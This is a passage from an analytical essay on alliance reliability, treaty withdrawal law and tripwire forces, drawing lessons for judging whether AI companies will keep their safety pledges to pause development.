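A shift in power can lead to broken promises because a state that has grown stronger may no longer need the ally it once sought, while one that has grown weaker may be unable to fight the war it promised to join. New institutions can also lead to broken promises because they bring in leaders who answer to different people and may never have wanted the treaty. Patell and Guest give much the same two reasons for doubting promises about AI, shifts in power and changes in the promiser's aims.

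On this argument, a two-year-old treaty with a party that has since had a revolution may be at greater risk than a much older treaty whose members have hardly changed. But the evidence is a correlation, and power and institutions tend to change in turbulent times, when an ally may have other reasons to stay out of a war.

Leeds also found that major powers were more likely than smaller states to violate their treaties, and nondemocratic states more likely than democracies. She argues that both lose less by breaking a treaty, because a major power can more easily do without a disappointed ally's goodwill, and a ruler who faces no election has less to fear from a public that dislikes broken promises.

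### Democracies and their neighborhoods

Erik Gartzke and Kristian Skrede Gleditsch disputed that democracies are more reliable allies in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies* (2004). They pointed out that elections regularly replace the government that made a promise. Most voters also know little about foreign policy, which gives organized interest groups more influence over it. They argued that democracies' long-lasting alliances prove little, because a treaty can last for decades without anyone having to fight for it, so they looked at whether allies intervened in wars.

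Democracies may also keep more of their promises because they choose them more cautiously. *Careful Commitments* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, 2015) argues that democratic leaders expect serious consequences for violating an alliance and design their alliances accordingly. If so, a high rate of fulfilment reflects what was promised as well as the kind of government that promised it.

The most serious challenge comes from Nieman and Gibler (2023), who argue in *Peaceful Neighborhoods and Democratic Differences* that what look like effects of democracy depend on where democracies are found. Many are in regions such as Western Europe, where neighbors have settled their territorial disputes, while autocracies more often still have such disputes with their neighbors. Nieman and Gibler also think that peace helps to produce democracy, because a country that fears no invasion can spend less on its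 army and has less reason to concentrate power. Once they account for the setting, they find that democracies are no more reliable than other states and that danger predicts broken promises. Their example of a democracy failing an ally is France, which abandoned Czechoslovakia in 1938.

Nieman and Gibler make two claims. The first is that alliances in peaceful regions have fewer chances to fail. This would explain why democracies break fewer promises in total, but not why they honor a larger share of the promises that are tested by war. Explaining the share also requires the second claim, that allies called on in dangerous regions are more tempted to ignore the call. This is plausible, since the war they would be joining is probably closer to home and more threatening. If that is right, a state's circumstances matter more than its form of government, which weakens Leeds's finding about democracy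 but fits well with her finding about changed power.

### The alliances that war never tests

All these estimates come from alliances that failed to prevent a war with one of their members. They leave out alliances that deterred every attacker. Schultz makes a similar argument about audience costs, that the threats most likely to work leave the least evidence.

A hypothetical set of 100 alliances shows how much this could matter. Members would honor the 50 firm alliances 90 percent of the time and the 50 doubtful ones 40 percent of the time, so the true average is 65 percent. Potential attackers can roughly tell the two kinds apart, so they attack 2 of the firm alliances and 18 of the doubtful ones. Allies will then keep their promises in about 9 of the 20 wars (0.9 × 2 + 0.4 × 18), and a researcher who studies those wars will report a reliability of 45 percent.

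The problem has probably grown since 1945. Storm counts 265 defense alliances formed between 1816 and 2003, 161 of them in 1945 or later, when wars between states became rarer. Wars tested 53 percent of the alliances active before 1945, but only 19 percent of those active afterwards. NATO is not counted among the tested alliances. Its members have invoked their mutual defense clause only once, after the September 11 attacks, which these studies leave out because the attackers were not a state.

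The estimates can also overstate how often allies keep their promises. Johnson and Wolford (2022), in *Alliance Reliability and Dispute Escalation*, use a game-theoretic model to show that the signs of unreliability that provoke a dispute also encourage the threatened state to make concessions. A state that doubts its ally will often give in before the fighting starts, as Czechoslovakia did in 1938 after France had made clear that it would not fight. Because there was no war, the data do not include France's failure. The data therefore leave out some of the most reliable alliances and some of the least reliable, and nobody knows how many of each.

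### When help short of war counts as a violation

Another problem is that the scoring rules give no partial credit. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann treat a state as a participant in a war if it loses at least 100 soldiers in battle or contributes at least 1,000 troops. They count an ally that promised to fight but met neither threshold as having broken its promise, even if it helped in other ways.

By this standard, the United States honored none of its defense commitments between 1945 and 2003, though this result rests on only five cases. Storm set out to explain the result, which is odd because the United States had 19 defense alliances with 71 states, and most of those alliances lasted. Two of the five cases come from the 1969 war between El Salvador and Honduras, when the United States was bound by two treaties to defend both sides and could not have fought for one without fighting the other.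 The other three are the 1971 war over Bangladesh and two crises over Taiwan.

Storm examines the Taiwan crisis of 1958. That August, Communist China began shelling Kinmen and Matsu, small islands near its coast where Taiwan's Nationalist government had stationed a third of its forces. The United States gave the Nationalists artillery and air-to-air missiles, enlarged its fleet in the area and escorted supply ships through international waters. It also landed howitzers that could fire nuclear shells. When an American destroyer, the *Hopewell*, went to help a Nationalist ship under attack, the Chinese torpedo boats left without firing at it. China declared a ceasefire on October 6, and the Nationalists kept the islands.

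Berkemeier and Fuhrmann count 1958 as a case of the United States violating its alliance. Storm argues that the United States honored the alliance, because its help achieved the treaty's purpose and American documents show that it was prepared to do more. The treaty was vague about what help each side owed the other. Storm wants researchers to study treaties one at a time, count arms, bases and other peacetime support, and rate compliance on a scale instead of yes or no.

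The criticism of the 1958 score is persuasive, but if any useful help can count as keeping a promise to defend an ally, as Storm proposes, a government that wants to avoid a war can send some weapons and claim to have done its duty. Judging by results is also risky, because an attacker may stop for reasons unrelated to the ally. Storm concedes that nobody can be sure what the United States would have done if China had continued. A better score for such cases might be "not fully tested", which would shrink an already small sample but avoid treating a guess about American intentions as a fact.

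### Using the record to judge AI pledges

We can't use a figure from the alliance record, such as 75 percent or two-thirds, as the chance that an AI developer will honor its promise to pause. Companies differ from states, and the figures also depend on which promises end up being tested, a process that works differently for AI developers.

An enemy usually decides when to test an alliance and has an incentive to pick a weak one. A developer has much more control over whether its own pledge is triggered. If keeping the pledge would be too burdensome, the developer can set the threshold out of reach or conclude that the model falls just short of it. The pledges that are triggered may therefore be the ones that are easy to keep, and a company's record would make it look more reliable than it is.

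Revisions create another problem because researchers score only the alliances in force when a war begins. A state that leaves an alliance before then is not counted as breaking its promise. Suppose a developer promises in January to pause if a model crosses a certain threshold, removes the promise in May and crosses the threshold in June. Under the same scoring rule, it would not have broken its promise. Anyone scoring AI pledges would need to count how many are still in force when their conditions are met, as well as how many of those developers then keep.

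There are also too few cases to calculate a meaningful rate. If developers had clearly been required to act on five promises and had kept four, their record would be 80 percent, but with a standard margin of error the underlying rate could be from about 28 to 99 percent.

How often allies keep their promises also depends on the kind of promise. In Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's data, they kept 41 percent of defense pacts and 50 percent of all alliances, so promises of other kinds, including neutrality, must have been kept more often than promises of defense. That higher rate may not carry over to AI pledges, even though they are mostly promises to hold back. Staying out of someone else's war is usually easier for a state than joining it, whereas holding back is harder for a developer than going ahead.

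Measured alliance reliability rose from about a quarter to three-quarters, partly because researchers read exactly what each ally had promised. Anyone judging an AI pledge should likewise start from its exact terms. Reiter and Greenhill (2024), in *Manipulating Public Beliefs about Alliance Compliance*, use two survey experiments with American adults to argue that vague treaty language lets leaders shape whether the public sees a violation. A vague safety pledge lets a company's executives do the same.

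Leeds's finding about changed circumstances is probably the part of the alliance research that applies best to AI companies. A company's revenue, computing power and lead over its rivals affect how much it would lose by pausing, much as a state's military power affects what it gains from an ally. A company's board, owners and legal form determine who decides, as political institutions do for a state. Both sets of factors can change quickly at a young company, as they have at Anthropic since 2023.

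A safety pledge's survival for two or three years is therefore weak evidence that it will hold. It may have lasted because no model came near the threshold, just as an alliance in a quiet region may last because nobody attacks. A regulator or customer relying on the pledge would learn more by checking it after a large investment, a change in who controls the board, or a rival taking the lead. If the company reaffirms the promise in the same terms once it has more to lose by holding back, that is better evidence than the original announcement.

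## How alliance treaties limit and release their members

Governments draft alliance treaties knowing that they may later want to stay out of an ally's war. They can limit which wars the treaty covers or reduce what they must do in those wars. They can also include a way to leave the treaty. AI developers face the same choices when they write a safety pledge.

### A treaty read clause by clause

Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy signed the Triple Alliance in May 1882. Its main obligations, as given in *Triple Alliance with Austria and Italy (May 20, 1882)*, from German History in Documents and Images, were:

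| Article | Trigger | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| II | France attacks Italy without direct provocation | Germany and Austria-Hungary help Italy with all their forces |
| II | France attacks Germany without direct provocation | Italy helps Germany in the same way |
| III | Two or more outside great powers attack a member without direct provocation | All members fight |
| IV | An outside great power threatens a member, which feels forced to make war on it | The others stay neutral in their ally's favor, and may join in if they wish |
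| V | One of these wars seems likely | Members consult in good time about military measures |

Italy had to help Germany against an unprovoked French attack, but it did not have to fight if France or Russia alone attacked Austria-Hungary. A member that started a war because it felt threatened could count only on its allies' friendly neutrality.

The treaty also barred its members from joining any alliance directed against one another. It ran for five years, and the members renewed it repeatedly. They promised to keep its existence secret, which made it less useful as a warning to France and meant the public could not hold leaders to it.

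In the summer of 1914, Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia, and Germany declared war on Russia and France. Italy stayed neutral. Because its allies had declared these wars themselves, it could argue that they had not been attacked without provocation and that it owed them no troops. Its later conduct is much harder to defend. In April 1915, while the alliance was still in force, Italy secretly agreed to enter the war on the side of Britain, France and Russia. It renounced the treaty in May and declared war on Austria-Hungary later that month.

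Italy was free to stay out of the war in 1914 largely because its treaty with Germany and Austria-Hungary required it to help only if they were attacked "without direct provocation." As Benson points out in *Unpacking Alliances* (2011), a member of an alliance with this condition does not break its word by staying out if it judges that its ally provoked the war. The ally and the adversary both have to guess what that member will decide.

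Other treaties combine a broad trigger with a light duty. Under the *Three Emperors' Treaty with Austria and Russia (June 18, 1881)*, if Germany, Austria-Hungary or Russia was at war with a fourth great power, the other two owed it benevolent neutrality, whoever had started the war. This promise was fairly easy to keep because it did not require them to fight.

### Which kinds of alliance go with fewer disputes

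Benson classified the alliances of 1816 to 2000 by their purpose and by the conditions they set. Some alliances try to compel an adversary to do something, and others try to deter it from starting something. Either kind may promise help in all circumstances or only in stated ones, which makes four types. In a fifth type, a deterrent alliance lets a member decline to fight, or decide how much help to give, even after an attack.

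| Type | What members promise | Number | Disputes, compared with having no alliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional compellent | To support each other in any war, including one they start | 33 | Members 249% more likely to start one |
| Conditional compellent | To use force if the target refuses a stated demand | 19 | Members no more likely to start one |
| Unconditional deterrent | To defend the status quo, striking first if necessary | 64 | Members 25% more likely to be the target of one |
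| Conditional deterrent | To fight if an adversary attacks | 139 | Members 18% less likely to be the target of one |
| Probabilistic deterrent | To help, with room to decline | 64 | No clear difference |

In the 1939 Pact of Steel, Germany and Italy made an unconditional compellent promise, which covered any war. Britain and France made a conditional one in 1832, when they agreed to drive Dutch troops out of Belgium if the Netherlands refused to withdraw them. The 1954 treaty between the United States and Taiwan was probabilistic, because each side promised only to act "in accordance with its constitutional processes", which left room for Congress to refuse. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann nevertheless counted the United States as violating that treaty in 1958.

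The 18 percent reduction for conditional deterrent alliances is small in absolute terms. In Benson's model, the chance that one state starts a dispute with another in a given year falls from 0.63 to 0.52 percent. The effect is larger when a weak state is allied with a major power. The chance of a violent attack then falls by 39 percent.

Unconditional deterrent alliances are associated with more disputes, which is surprising because a promise that covers more situations ought to discourage more attackers. One possible explanation is that states sign these treaties when war is already approaching, as Britain did with Poland on August 25, 1939, a week before Germany invaded. Another is that these treaties allow members to strike first, which gives a nervous adversary a reason to attack sooner. Benson cannot separate the two explanations with these data. Under either explanation, a clear condition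 may help keep the peace by showing an adversary that it is safe as long as it does not attack.

### Who writes limited promises

Alliance treaties often limit what their members promise. Chiba and colleagues examined the original terms of 536 alliances signed between 1815 and 2003, leaving out pure nonaggression pacts. In 171 of them (32 percent), members promised only to consult in a crisis. Of the 260 alliances that included a promise of defense, 116 (45 percent) limited it to certain adversaries, certain places or unprovoked attacks.

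Britain and France signed a consultation pact in 1912. They stated that neither was committed to fighting, but their military staffs went on planning for a joint war. Germany therefore had some reason to expect that Britain might fight alongside France, though less than a full alliance would have given it.

Democracies are especially likely to use such terms. The chance that an alliance requires only consultation is 20 percent if none of its founders is a democracy, 35 percent if half are and 55 percent if all are, with other factors held at their averages. Defense pacts with more democratic founders are also more likely to limit the circumstances that trigger them, although this result weakens when the researchers count any alliance with at least one democracy as democratic. The pattern fits the researchers' argument that democratic leaders promise cautiously because they fear the consequences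 of breaking their word.

Fjelstul and Reiter (2019), in *Explaining incompleteness and conditionality in alliance agreements*, propose a less flattering motive, which is that democracies particularly favor conditions that make a member's obligations less clear. A treaty can be limited to "attacks by France" or to "unprovoked attacks", but outsiders can check much more easily whether France attacked than whether an attack was unprovoked. A leader who wants to avoid blame may therefore prefer the "unprovoked" condition. Both accounts hold that leaders draft treaties with later accusations in mind, but they differ on whether this makes the promise easy to keep or makes violations hard to prove.

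A state that doubts its partner has reason to want stronger terms. *Reputation, Symmetry, and Alliance Design* (Mattes 2012), a study of bilateral alliances signed between 1919 and 2001, argues that states accept more burdensome provisions when a prospective member has violated alliances before. One provision links the alliance to another issue, such as trade or aid, so that a member that fails to fight loses that benefit too. Another sets up joint military institutions, which are expensive to build and make it easier to fight together. A wary state presumably also needs enough bargaining power to get these terms, so a small country seeking protection from a great power may have to take what it is offered.

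Leppo's University of Georgia dissertation, *Crafting Commitment*, treats precise triggers and joint institutions as ways for a state to manage the fear that its ally will abandon it and the opposite fear that its ally will drag it into an unwanted war. A state can also protect itself outside the treaty. According to *International reputation and alliance portfolios*, states with unreliable partners sign more bilateral alliances to spread their risk.

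### What a narrow promise gives up

A narrow promise should be easier to keep because it asks for less. Chiba and colleagues offer only indirect evidence for this, since they studied how states design alliances and did not measure whether states later honored them. Their findings do help explain why Gartzke and Gleditsch disagreed with Leeds about how reliable democracies are as allies. Gartzke and Gleditsch's main analysis counted every war involving a partner in a defense pact, whether or not the treaty covered it, so a democracy looks unreliable when it stays out of a war that its treaty deliberately excluded.

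An invented example shows why a high rate of kept promises can mislead. Suppose a state would defend its ally 90 percent of the time against a northern enemy but only 30 percent of the time against a southern one. With no promise of help, each enemy would attack the ally ten times over a long period. The state can promise to help against both enemies or only against the northern one. For simplicity, assume the northern enemy attacks ten times under either promise, but a promise covering the southern enemy deters three of its ten attacks.

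| | Northern enemy only | Both enemies |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on the ally | 20 | 17 |
| Attacks covered by the promise | 10 | 17 |
| Times the state helps | 9 | About 11 |
| Share of promises kept | 90% | 65% |

The broad promise makes the state look less reliable, but its ally suffers fewer attacks and gets more help. The downside is that the state fights roughly two wars that it could have stayed out of without breaking its word.

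Chiba and colleagues point out that an ally can drag a state into a war only if staying out would hurt the state. Otherwise the state could refuse, and the ally, knowing this, would behave more carefully. The penalty for breaking a promise therefore makes the promise both believable and dangerous to the state that gives it. A state that expects a heavy penalty has good reason to promise less, so if it makes a broad promise anyway, that promise deserves more trust.

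Likewise, an AI developer that would lose many staff or customers by breaking a pledge has the strongest reason to set a high capability threshold or promise only to "consider" a pause. If such a developer still commits to stopping at a threshold it expects to reach, the pledge is better evidence of its intentions than the same words from a company that would lose nothing by breaking them.

### Changed circumstances in law

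Governments that want to leave a treaty often say that circumstances have changed, but international law seldom accepts this as a reason. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (FCDO, 1980), a state may leave in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties agree. If the treaty has no exit clause, a state may leave without the others' consent only if the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies it, and it must give at least twelve months' notice.

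Lawyers call the doctrine of changed circumstances *rebus sic stantibus*, Latin for "things standing thus". Article 62 of the convention allows a state to use it only if all of the following are true:

- The change is fundamental, and the parties did not foresee it.
- The earlier circumstances were an essential basis of their consent.
- The change radically transforms what the state still has to do under the treaty.

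A state cannot use the doctrine to escape a treaty that sets a boundary, or to benefit from a change that its own breach caused. It also loses the right to invoke the doctrine if it learns of the change and goes on treating the treaty as valid. A state that invokes the doctrine must tell the other parties what it intends to do and why, and normally wait at least three months for objections. If another party objects, the parties must seek a peaceful settlement.

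Hungary tested these limits before the International Court of Justice in a case decided in 1997. In 1977, Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed to build a joint system of dams and locks on the Danube. Hungary stopped work in 1989 because it was concerned about environmental damage. Czechoslovakia then prepared its own version, which took 80 to 90 percent of the river's water. In May 1992, Hungary announced that the treaty would end six days later.

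Hungary argued that almost all the circumstances behind the treaty had changed. The two governments had designed the project as part of socialist integration, which had since collapsed along with their planned economies. Hungary also said that a treaty meant to be compatible with protecting nature had become "a prescription for environmental disaster". Slovakia, which inherited the dispute when Czechoslovakia split, replied that none of this had altered Hungary's obligations.

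The court rejected Hungary's plea. It found that the political and economic changes were not closely enough tied to the treaty's purpose, and that the treaty already had provisions for taking new environmental knowledge into account. *The Hague duel* (The Slovak Spectator, 1997) reports that the judges also held, by 14 votes to 1, that Hungary had not been entitled to suspend and abandon the work. The court found that Czechoslovakia had also acted unlawfully by diverting the river, but that even violations by both sides had not ended the treaty.

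The end of communism in Hungary and Czechoslovakia was not enough to release Hungary from its treaty under the doctrine of fundamental change of circumstances, so little else will be. Binder (2022), in *The 25th Anniversary of the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Case*, considers the doctrine a very limited tool, even for a state with serious environmental concerns.

AI developers' usual excuse for ending a pause, that a rival has released a system, would probably fail the Article 62 test. A company that promises to pause already knows that its rivals may not, so a rival's release is hardly unforeseen. The release also puts the company at a greater disadvantage while it waits, but it doesn't change what the company promised to do. Article 62 legally binds only states, but it offers a useful standard for judging whether a change is serious enough to excuse a company from its pledge. A competitor clause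 is much easier to satisfy because it lets a company abandon its pledge over a foreseeable event.

### Exit clauses and notice

Because the default rules are strict, states often include withdrawal clauses in their treaties. Under Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, a member may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice to the other members and the UN Security Council, and explain what those events are. It doesn't need a court to agree that the events were extraordinary.

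The notice period for leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gives other governments time to respond. North Korea announced its withdrawal in March 1993. After talks with the United States, it suspended the withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and claimed that it needed to wait only the one remaining day. Members have never agreed on whether that withdrawal was valid.

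### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 is closer to an AI safety pledge than many of the treaties discussed so far, because it contains promises of restraint rather than promises to fight. The United States and the Soviet Union each agreed not to build a nationwide defense against the other's nuclear missiles. Such a defense would have given the other side a reason to build more missiles to overcome it. Over the next thirty years, the two governments amended the treaty, the Soviet Union violated it, and the United States withdrew from it.

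An amendment changes a promise with the agreement of those it was made to. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two missile defense sites each, and in 1974 they signed a protocol that reduced the limit to one.

A breach violates a promise that is still in force. In 1983, American satellites spotted a large radar that the Soviet Union was building near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only at the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, because a radar in the interior could help to guide a nationwide missile defense. The Soviet government denied wrongdoing for years, but in 1989 its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted the violation, and the Soviet Union agreed to dismantle the radar. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, a serious enough breach of a two-member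 treaty entitles the other party to end or suspend it, but the United States stayed in the treaty.

Some treaties let members end their commitment by withdrawing. The ABM Treaty had a withdrawal clause much like the Non-Proliferation Treaty's, but it required six months' notice. By 2001, President George W. Bush wanted defenses against missiles from countries such as North Korea and Iran. He tried to persuade Russia to set the treaty aside jointly. When that failed, he gave notice on December 13, and the treaty ended on June 13, 2002. Two days later, work began on interceptor silos in Alaska.

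Bush argued, in effect, that circumstances had changed because the Soviet Union no longer existed and more countries were developing long-range missiles. He might well have lost under Article 62, since the United States could still have done what it had promised in 1972. The withdrawal clause did not require him to prove his case to anyone. Some members of the House of Representatives sued, arguing that he needed the consent of Congress, but a federal judge dismissed the suit.

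The withdrawal fits Leeds's finding that shifts in power predict broken alliances. In 1972 the Soviet Union was the United States' equal and could have matched any defense it built. By 2001 Russia was much weaker, and the United States had less to gain from mutual restraint. The treaty's exit clause let the United States respond to this shift by withdrawing lawfully instead of violating the treaty.

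The United States avoided an accusation of cheating by following the treaty's rules for withdrawal, but it could not make Russia continue its own restraint. President Vladimir Putin called the withdrawal a mistake, though he said that it did not threaten Russia's security. The day after the treaty ended, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, which would have eliminated land-based missiles with multiple warheads but had never taken effect. In 2018, Putin presented a new generation of nuclear weapons as a response to the American withdrawal.

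### Exit terms for a safety pledge

When an AI company weakens its safety framework, it usually calls the change an update. In treaty terms, the change is closer to a partial withdrawal, because none of the people relying on the promise has agreed to it. Under the Vienna Convention, a state that withdraws must give up the whole treaty, unless the treaty or the other parties allow it to drop only part. An AI company, by contrast, can delete its promise to pause and still advertise the rest of its framework.

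A notice period would make an open revision much less tempting. In the earlier invented example, skipping the promised eight weeks of safeguards was worth $400 million, or $800 million after a rival moved first. Openly revising the promise cost only about $300 million, so revising was profitable in both cases.

Now suppose the developer must give 90 days' notice before weakening its policy. The eight weeks will be over before the new terms take effect, so revising the policy would gain it nothing on this model. It could still release the model immediately, but that would openly breach the policy and cost it the full $1 billion. Waiting is therefore the better choice even after the rival's release. The developer would break its promise only if immediate release gained it more than $1 billion.

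A developer could get around the notice period by announcing the change well before its model was ready. Outsiders would then at least have three months to object, move their business elsewhere or press for a law. The greater weakness is that a company that can rewrite its policy alone can also delete the notice period. To be credible, the notice period has to be in something the company cannot change by itself, such as a law or a contract with its customers. A contract could also let customers leave without penalty if the developer weakens its pledge, which would link the safety promise to the company's revenue, much as some states link an alliance to trade.

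## Small garrisons meant to force a country into war

The signers of a treaty or contract can still argue about what they owe. Governments have sometimes tried to prevent this by posting a few of their own soldiers where an invader would have to kill them. This garrison, called a tripwire force, is too small to win a battle, but its losses are supposed to draw the country that sent it into the war. Thomas Schelling, an American economist who studied nuclear strategy, made the idea famous in the 1960s with the example of West Berlin.

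### Schelling's argument about Berlin

Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment* (1966), distinguished defending one's own country from defending another. When Winston Churchill said that the British would fight on the beaches, nobody imagined that he had first worked out whether fighting was worthwhile. But Britain declared war over Poland as a matter of policy, and could have chosen not to. Many territories are not worth a war, so a threat to fight for another country's land can easily sound like a bluff.

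West Berlin was an extreme case because it lay deep inside communist East Germany. The Western allies kept about 12,000 troops there, 7,000 of them American, who could not have stopped the Soviet army. Schelling asked what they could do and answered, "Bluntly, they can die." His argument runs as follows:

1. The city is so small that the Soviet army cannot attack it without fighting the garrison.
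2. American soldiers die.
3. Their deaths put American pride, honor and reputation at stake, and the public demands a response.
4. The president sends more forces, because accepting the defeat would now be worse for him than fighting.
5. Soviet leaders foresee all of this and leave the city alone.

To deter an attack, a garrison must raise the attacker's expected loss above what it would gain. Suppose an attacker would gain 10 points by taking a territory and lose 40 points in a war with its defender. If it thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the defender will fight, its expected loss is 8 points, and it attacks. If a garrison raises that chance to 23 percent, the expected loss is 9.2 points, and the attacker still attacks. If the garrison raises the chance to 30 percent, the expected loss is 12 points, and the attacker is deterred.

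If the war could turn nuclear, the loss might be 1,000 points instead of 40, and even a 2 percent chance of that loss would be enough to deter. Schelling was writing about two nuclear powers, so his argument could hold even with considerable doubt about whether the president would respond. Without nuclear weapons, the garrison has to make a response much more likely in order to deter.

### How the argument can fail

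*Death Without Deterrence, or Why Tripwire Forces Are Not Enough* (Poast and Reiter, 2021) disputes most of these steps. Soldiers' deaths may make the public want to withdraw the troops. The United States withdrew from Lebanon in the early 1980s and from Somalia in the 1990s after losing troops there. In October 1941, attacks on two American destroyers in the Atlantic killed 126 people, but President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation, and naval recruitment fell by 15 percent. These are imperfect tests of Schelling's argument, because the troops in Lebanon and Somalia were peacekeepers who had not been posted to guarantee an ally's defense.

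Even if the public would demand a response, the attacker may not expect it to. Japan in 1941, Argentina in 1982 and Iraq in 1990 all assumed that the American or British public would prefer peace to a long war. They were wrong, but because they believed this, the prospect of a response did not deter them.

An attacker may also expect a response but hope to finish before it arrives, which strategists call a *fait accompli*. In a 2016 war game by the US research organization RAND, Russian forces reached the outskirts of the Estonian and Latvian capitals in about 60 hours. An attacker that has had time to dig in will lose less in the war that follows. In the example above, if digging in reduced the loss from 40 points to 25, a 30 percent chance of war would no longer deter the attack.

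Poast and Reiter draw their main evidence from Korea. In March 1949 the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, asked Joseph Stalin to support an invasion of the South. Stalin asked how many American troops were there. Kim said there might be 20,000, and he put the South Korean army at 60,000. Stalin refused. By September the North Koreans estimated that between 500 and 2,400 American troops remained. Stalin approved the invasion in April 1950, on the understanding that it would end before the United States could send substantial help. When he heard about the first American casualties in June, he urged Kim to move faster.

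The small American force failed to deter the attack even though the United States was willing to resist it, as its intervention showed. But troop numbers were not all that changed between 1949 and 1950. Mao Zedong's communists had also won the Chinese civil war, and Stalin saw a Korean war as a way to keep China from challenging his leadership of the communist world. The records show that he cared about the number of American troops, but they do not show that their departure was enough to change his mind.

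The two political scientists apply the same reasoning to Belgium in 1914. Germany planned to defeat France quickly by marching through Belgium, and it first had to seize the fortress city of Liège. The Belgian chief of staff thought the city needed 60,000 defenders, but it had about 25,000, none of them British. German generals already assumed that Britain would join the war and that its army would arrive too late to matter. The deaths of a few hundred British soldiers would therefore not have changed the generals' expectations, but a large British force at Liège might have ruined their timetable. This argument is plausible but hard to test, and Belgium's neutrality made such a deployment politically difficult.

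Berlin is weak evidence for Schelling's argument because the garrison may have seemed to deter an attack that nobody intended to make. Soviet and East German records contain no plan to invade West Berlin in 1948 or in the crises of 1958 to 1961. The East German government was mainly worried about the number of people leaving for the West, and in 1961 it closed the border.

### Governments that prefer to keep a way out

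Reiter (2025) goes further in *Untied Hands*, arguing that states rarely try to bind themselves. Leaders fear being dragged into the wrong war more than they value a stronger threat, so they make commitments that leave them a way out. In Reiter's view, this helps explain why crises almost never escalate into unintended wars.

The book's chapter on garrisons, *Tripwire Force Deployments*, examines American troops in Cold War Europe. Reiter finds that Presidents Truman, Eisenhower and Kennedy did not send small contingents there to deter the Soviet Union with the prospect of their deaths. During the Berlin crises of 1958–59 and 1961, American officials feared that losing some soldiers might pull the country into a war it did not want, so they took steps to make such deaths, and any escalation after them, less likely. Elsewhere, governments with the same fear have withdrawn their troops.

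The officials' caution also supports part of Schelling's argument. They would have had little reason to protect the garrison from an incident if they had been confident that they could ignore one, so they seem to have believed that dead soldiers might force them to fight. A garrison therefore binds a government only if the government cannot easily move it out of danger when a crisis begins.

### Where small garrisons seem to have worked

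Slack (2018) argues in *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence*, a University of Chicago dissertation, that a small garrison can deter an invasion even without nuclear weapons, as long as its country can send a much larger force afterwards. Killing uniformed soldiers inflames nationalism in their home country, which makes a response likely. The attacker has reason to fear that response because the reinforcements could retake the territory or turn a quick conquest into a long war. They have to arrive quickly if the two sides are similar in strength, but not if the defender is far stronger.

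Slack identified 36 crises between 1945 and 1986 in which an outside power tried to protect a threatened state or territory. In 11 of them the defender had a tripwire force, defined as at least 300 troops facing local odds of 8 to 1 or worse.

| Could the defender send a large force afterwards? | Crises with a tripwire force | Crises that ended in conventional war |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 8 | 0 |
| No | 3 | 2 |

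The two wars were India's 1961 seizure of Goa from Portugal and Turkey's 1974 invasion of Cyprus, where Greece had troops. If the two wars had been distributed at random among the 11 crises, the chance of both being in the group of three would have been about 5 percent.

That is suggestive, but the cases are few and how to count them is open to dispute. The list counts Berlin in 1948 as a success for deterrence, although Stalin apparently had no plan to invade. It includes only crises in which the defender saw the danger and responded with a threat or troop movements, and it leaves out Korea in 1950. The table also compares garrisons with and without reinforcements, so it can't show whether a garrison is better than none.

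Chad allows a more direct comparison, because French troops came and went several times between 1978 and 1987. Libya repeatedly chose open war in Chad when the troops were absent, despite French warnings, and avoided it when they were present. But once Chad's own army grew strong enough to attack Libyan forces, Libya began to bomb airfields where it knew French troops were stationed. France then risked being drawn into a war that Chad had helped to escalate.

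In Cyprus, the attack on the garrison created enormous pressure on Greece to respond, but its military leaders would not carry out the response. Greek politicians threatened war and repeatedly ordered reinforcements to the island. The military leaders thought this was folly because Turkey controlled the air and sea, so they undermined the orders and conspired against the regime, which soon collapsed.

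Attackers also look for ways around a garrison. In the Taiwan Strait, China delayed its plans to invade the Dachen Islands while American ships were visiting, but went ahead once it was clear they would not stay. During the 1958 crisis, Chinese forces stopped firing on Nationalist supply ships with an American escort but kept attacking those without one. Slack concludes that tripwires deter open invasion but leave attackers free to try shelling, blockades or subversion, which are less likely to win territory.

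*Being There*, a draft paper by Gartzke and Kagotani (2017), covers American allies since 1950. It compares how fast US spending on troops in each ally grew, relative to overall spending, with the share of the ally's rivals that started a militarized dispute in a given year. The predicted share fell from 25 percent at the low end of the spending growth scale to 9 percent at the high end. When the troops were near an ally but not on its soil, the predicted share instead rose from 13 to 65 percent.

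These figures compare extremes. A 100-point increase in troops on an ally's soil, on a scale plotted over 1,300 points, lowered the odds of a dispute by only about 9 percent. The figures also cover large deployments, which can deter because they can fight. The evidence on troops abroad is also mixed. Slack notes that Matthew Fuhrmann and Todd Sechser found no significant link between stationed forces and the start of disputes.

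Gartzke and Kagotani think the troops work by showing rivals how highly Washington ranks an ally, rather than by forcing the United States to intervene. Stationing them in one country uses money that Washington could have spent elsewhere. Forces kept nearby leave the defender free to help or not, which makes rivals more inclined to test whether it will. If Gartzke and Kagotani are right, the flexibility that Reiter's governments value exposes their allies to more frequent challenges.

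### What the public would support

Whether soldiers' deaths would really create pressure for war is partly a question about public opinion. Steven Ward and Paul Musgrave reported an early test in a 2018 article for Good Authority, a political science website. They showed 1,200 people five pairs of scenarios in which one country attacked another, and randomly varied 15 details of each. They could then estimate how much each detail changed support for American intervention:

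| Detail of the scenario | Compared with | Change in support |
|---|---|---|
| Tens of thousands of US troops in the victim country | No troops | About +3 points |
| A few thousand US troops there | No troops | About +3 points |
| A US alliance with the victim | No alliance | About +5 points |
| Roughly even odds of success | Almost certain success | About −6 points |
| Probable failure | Almost certain success | About −15 points |
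| Several thousand expected US casualties | Several hundred | About −8 points |
| More than 10,000 expected US casualties | Several hundred | About −17 points |

A garrison had about as much effect as a treaty, and much less than the expected cost of the war. The garrison's size hardly mattered, as Schelling would have predicted, but the effect was small at any size.

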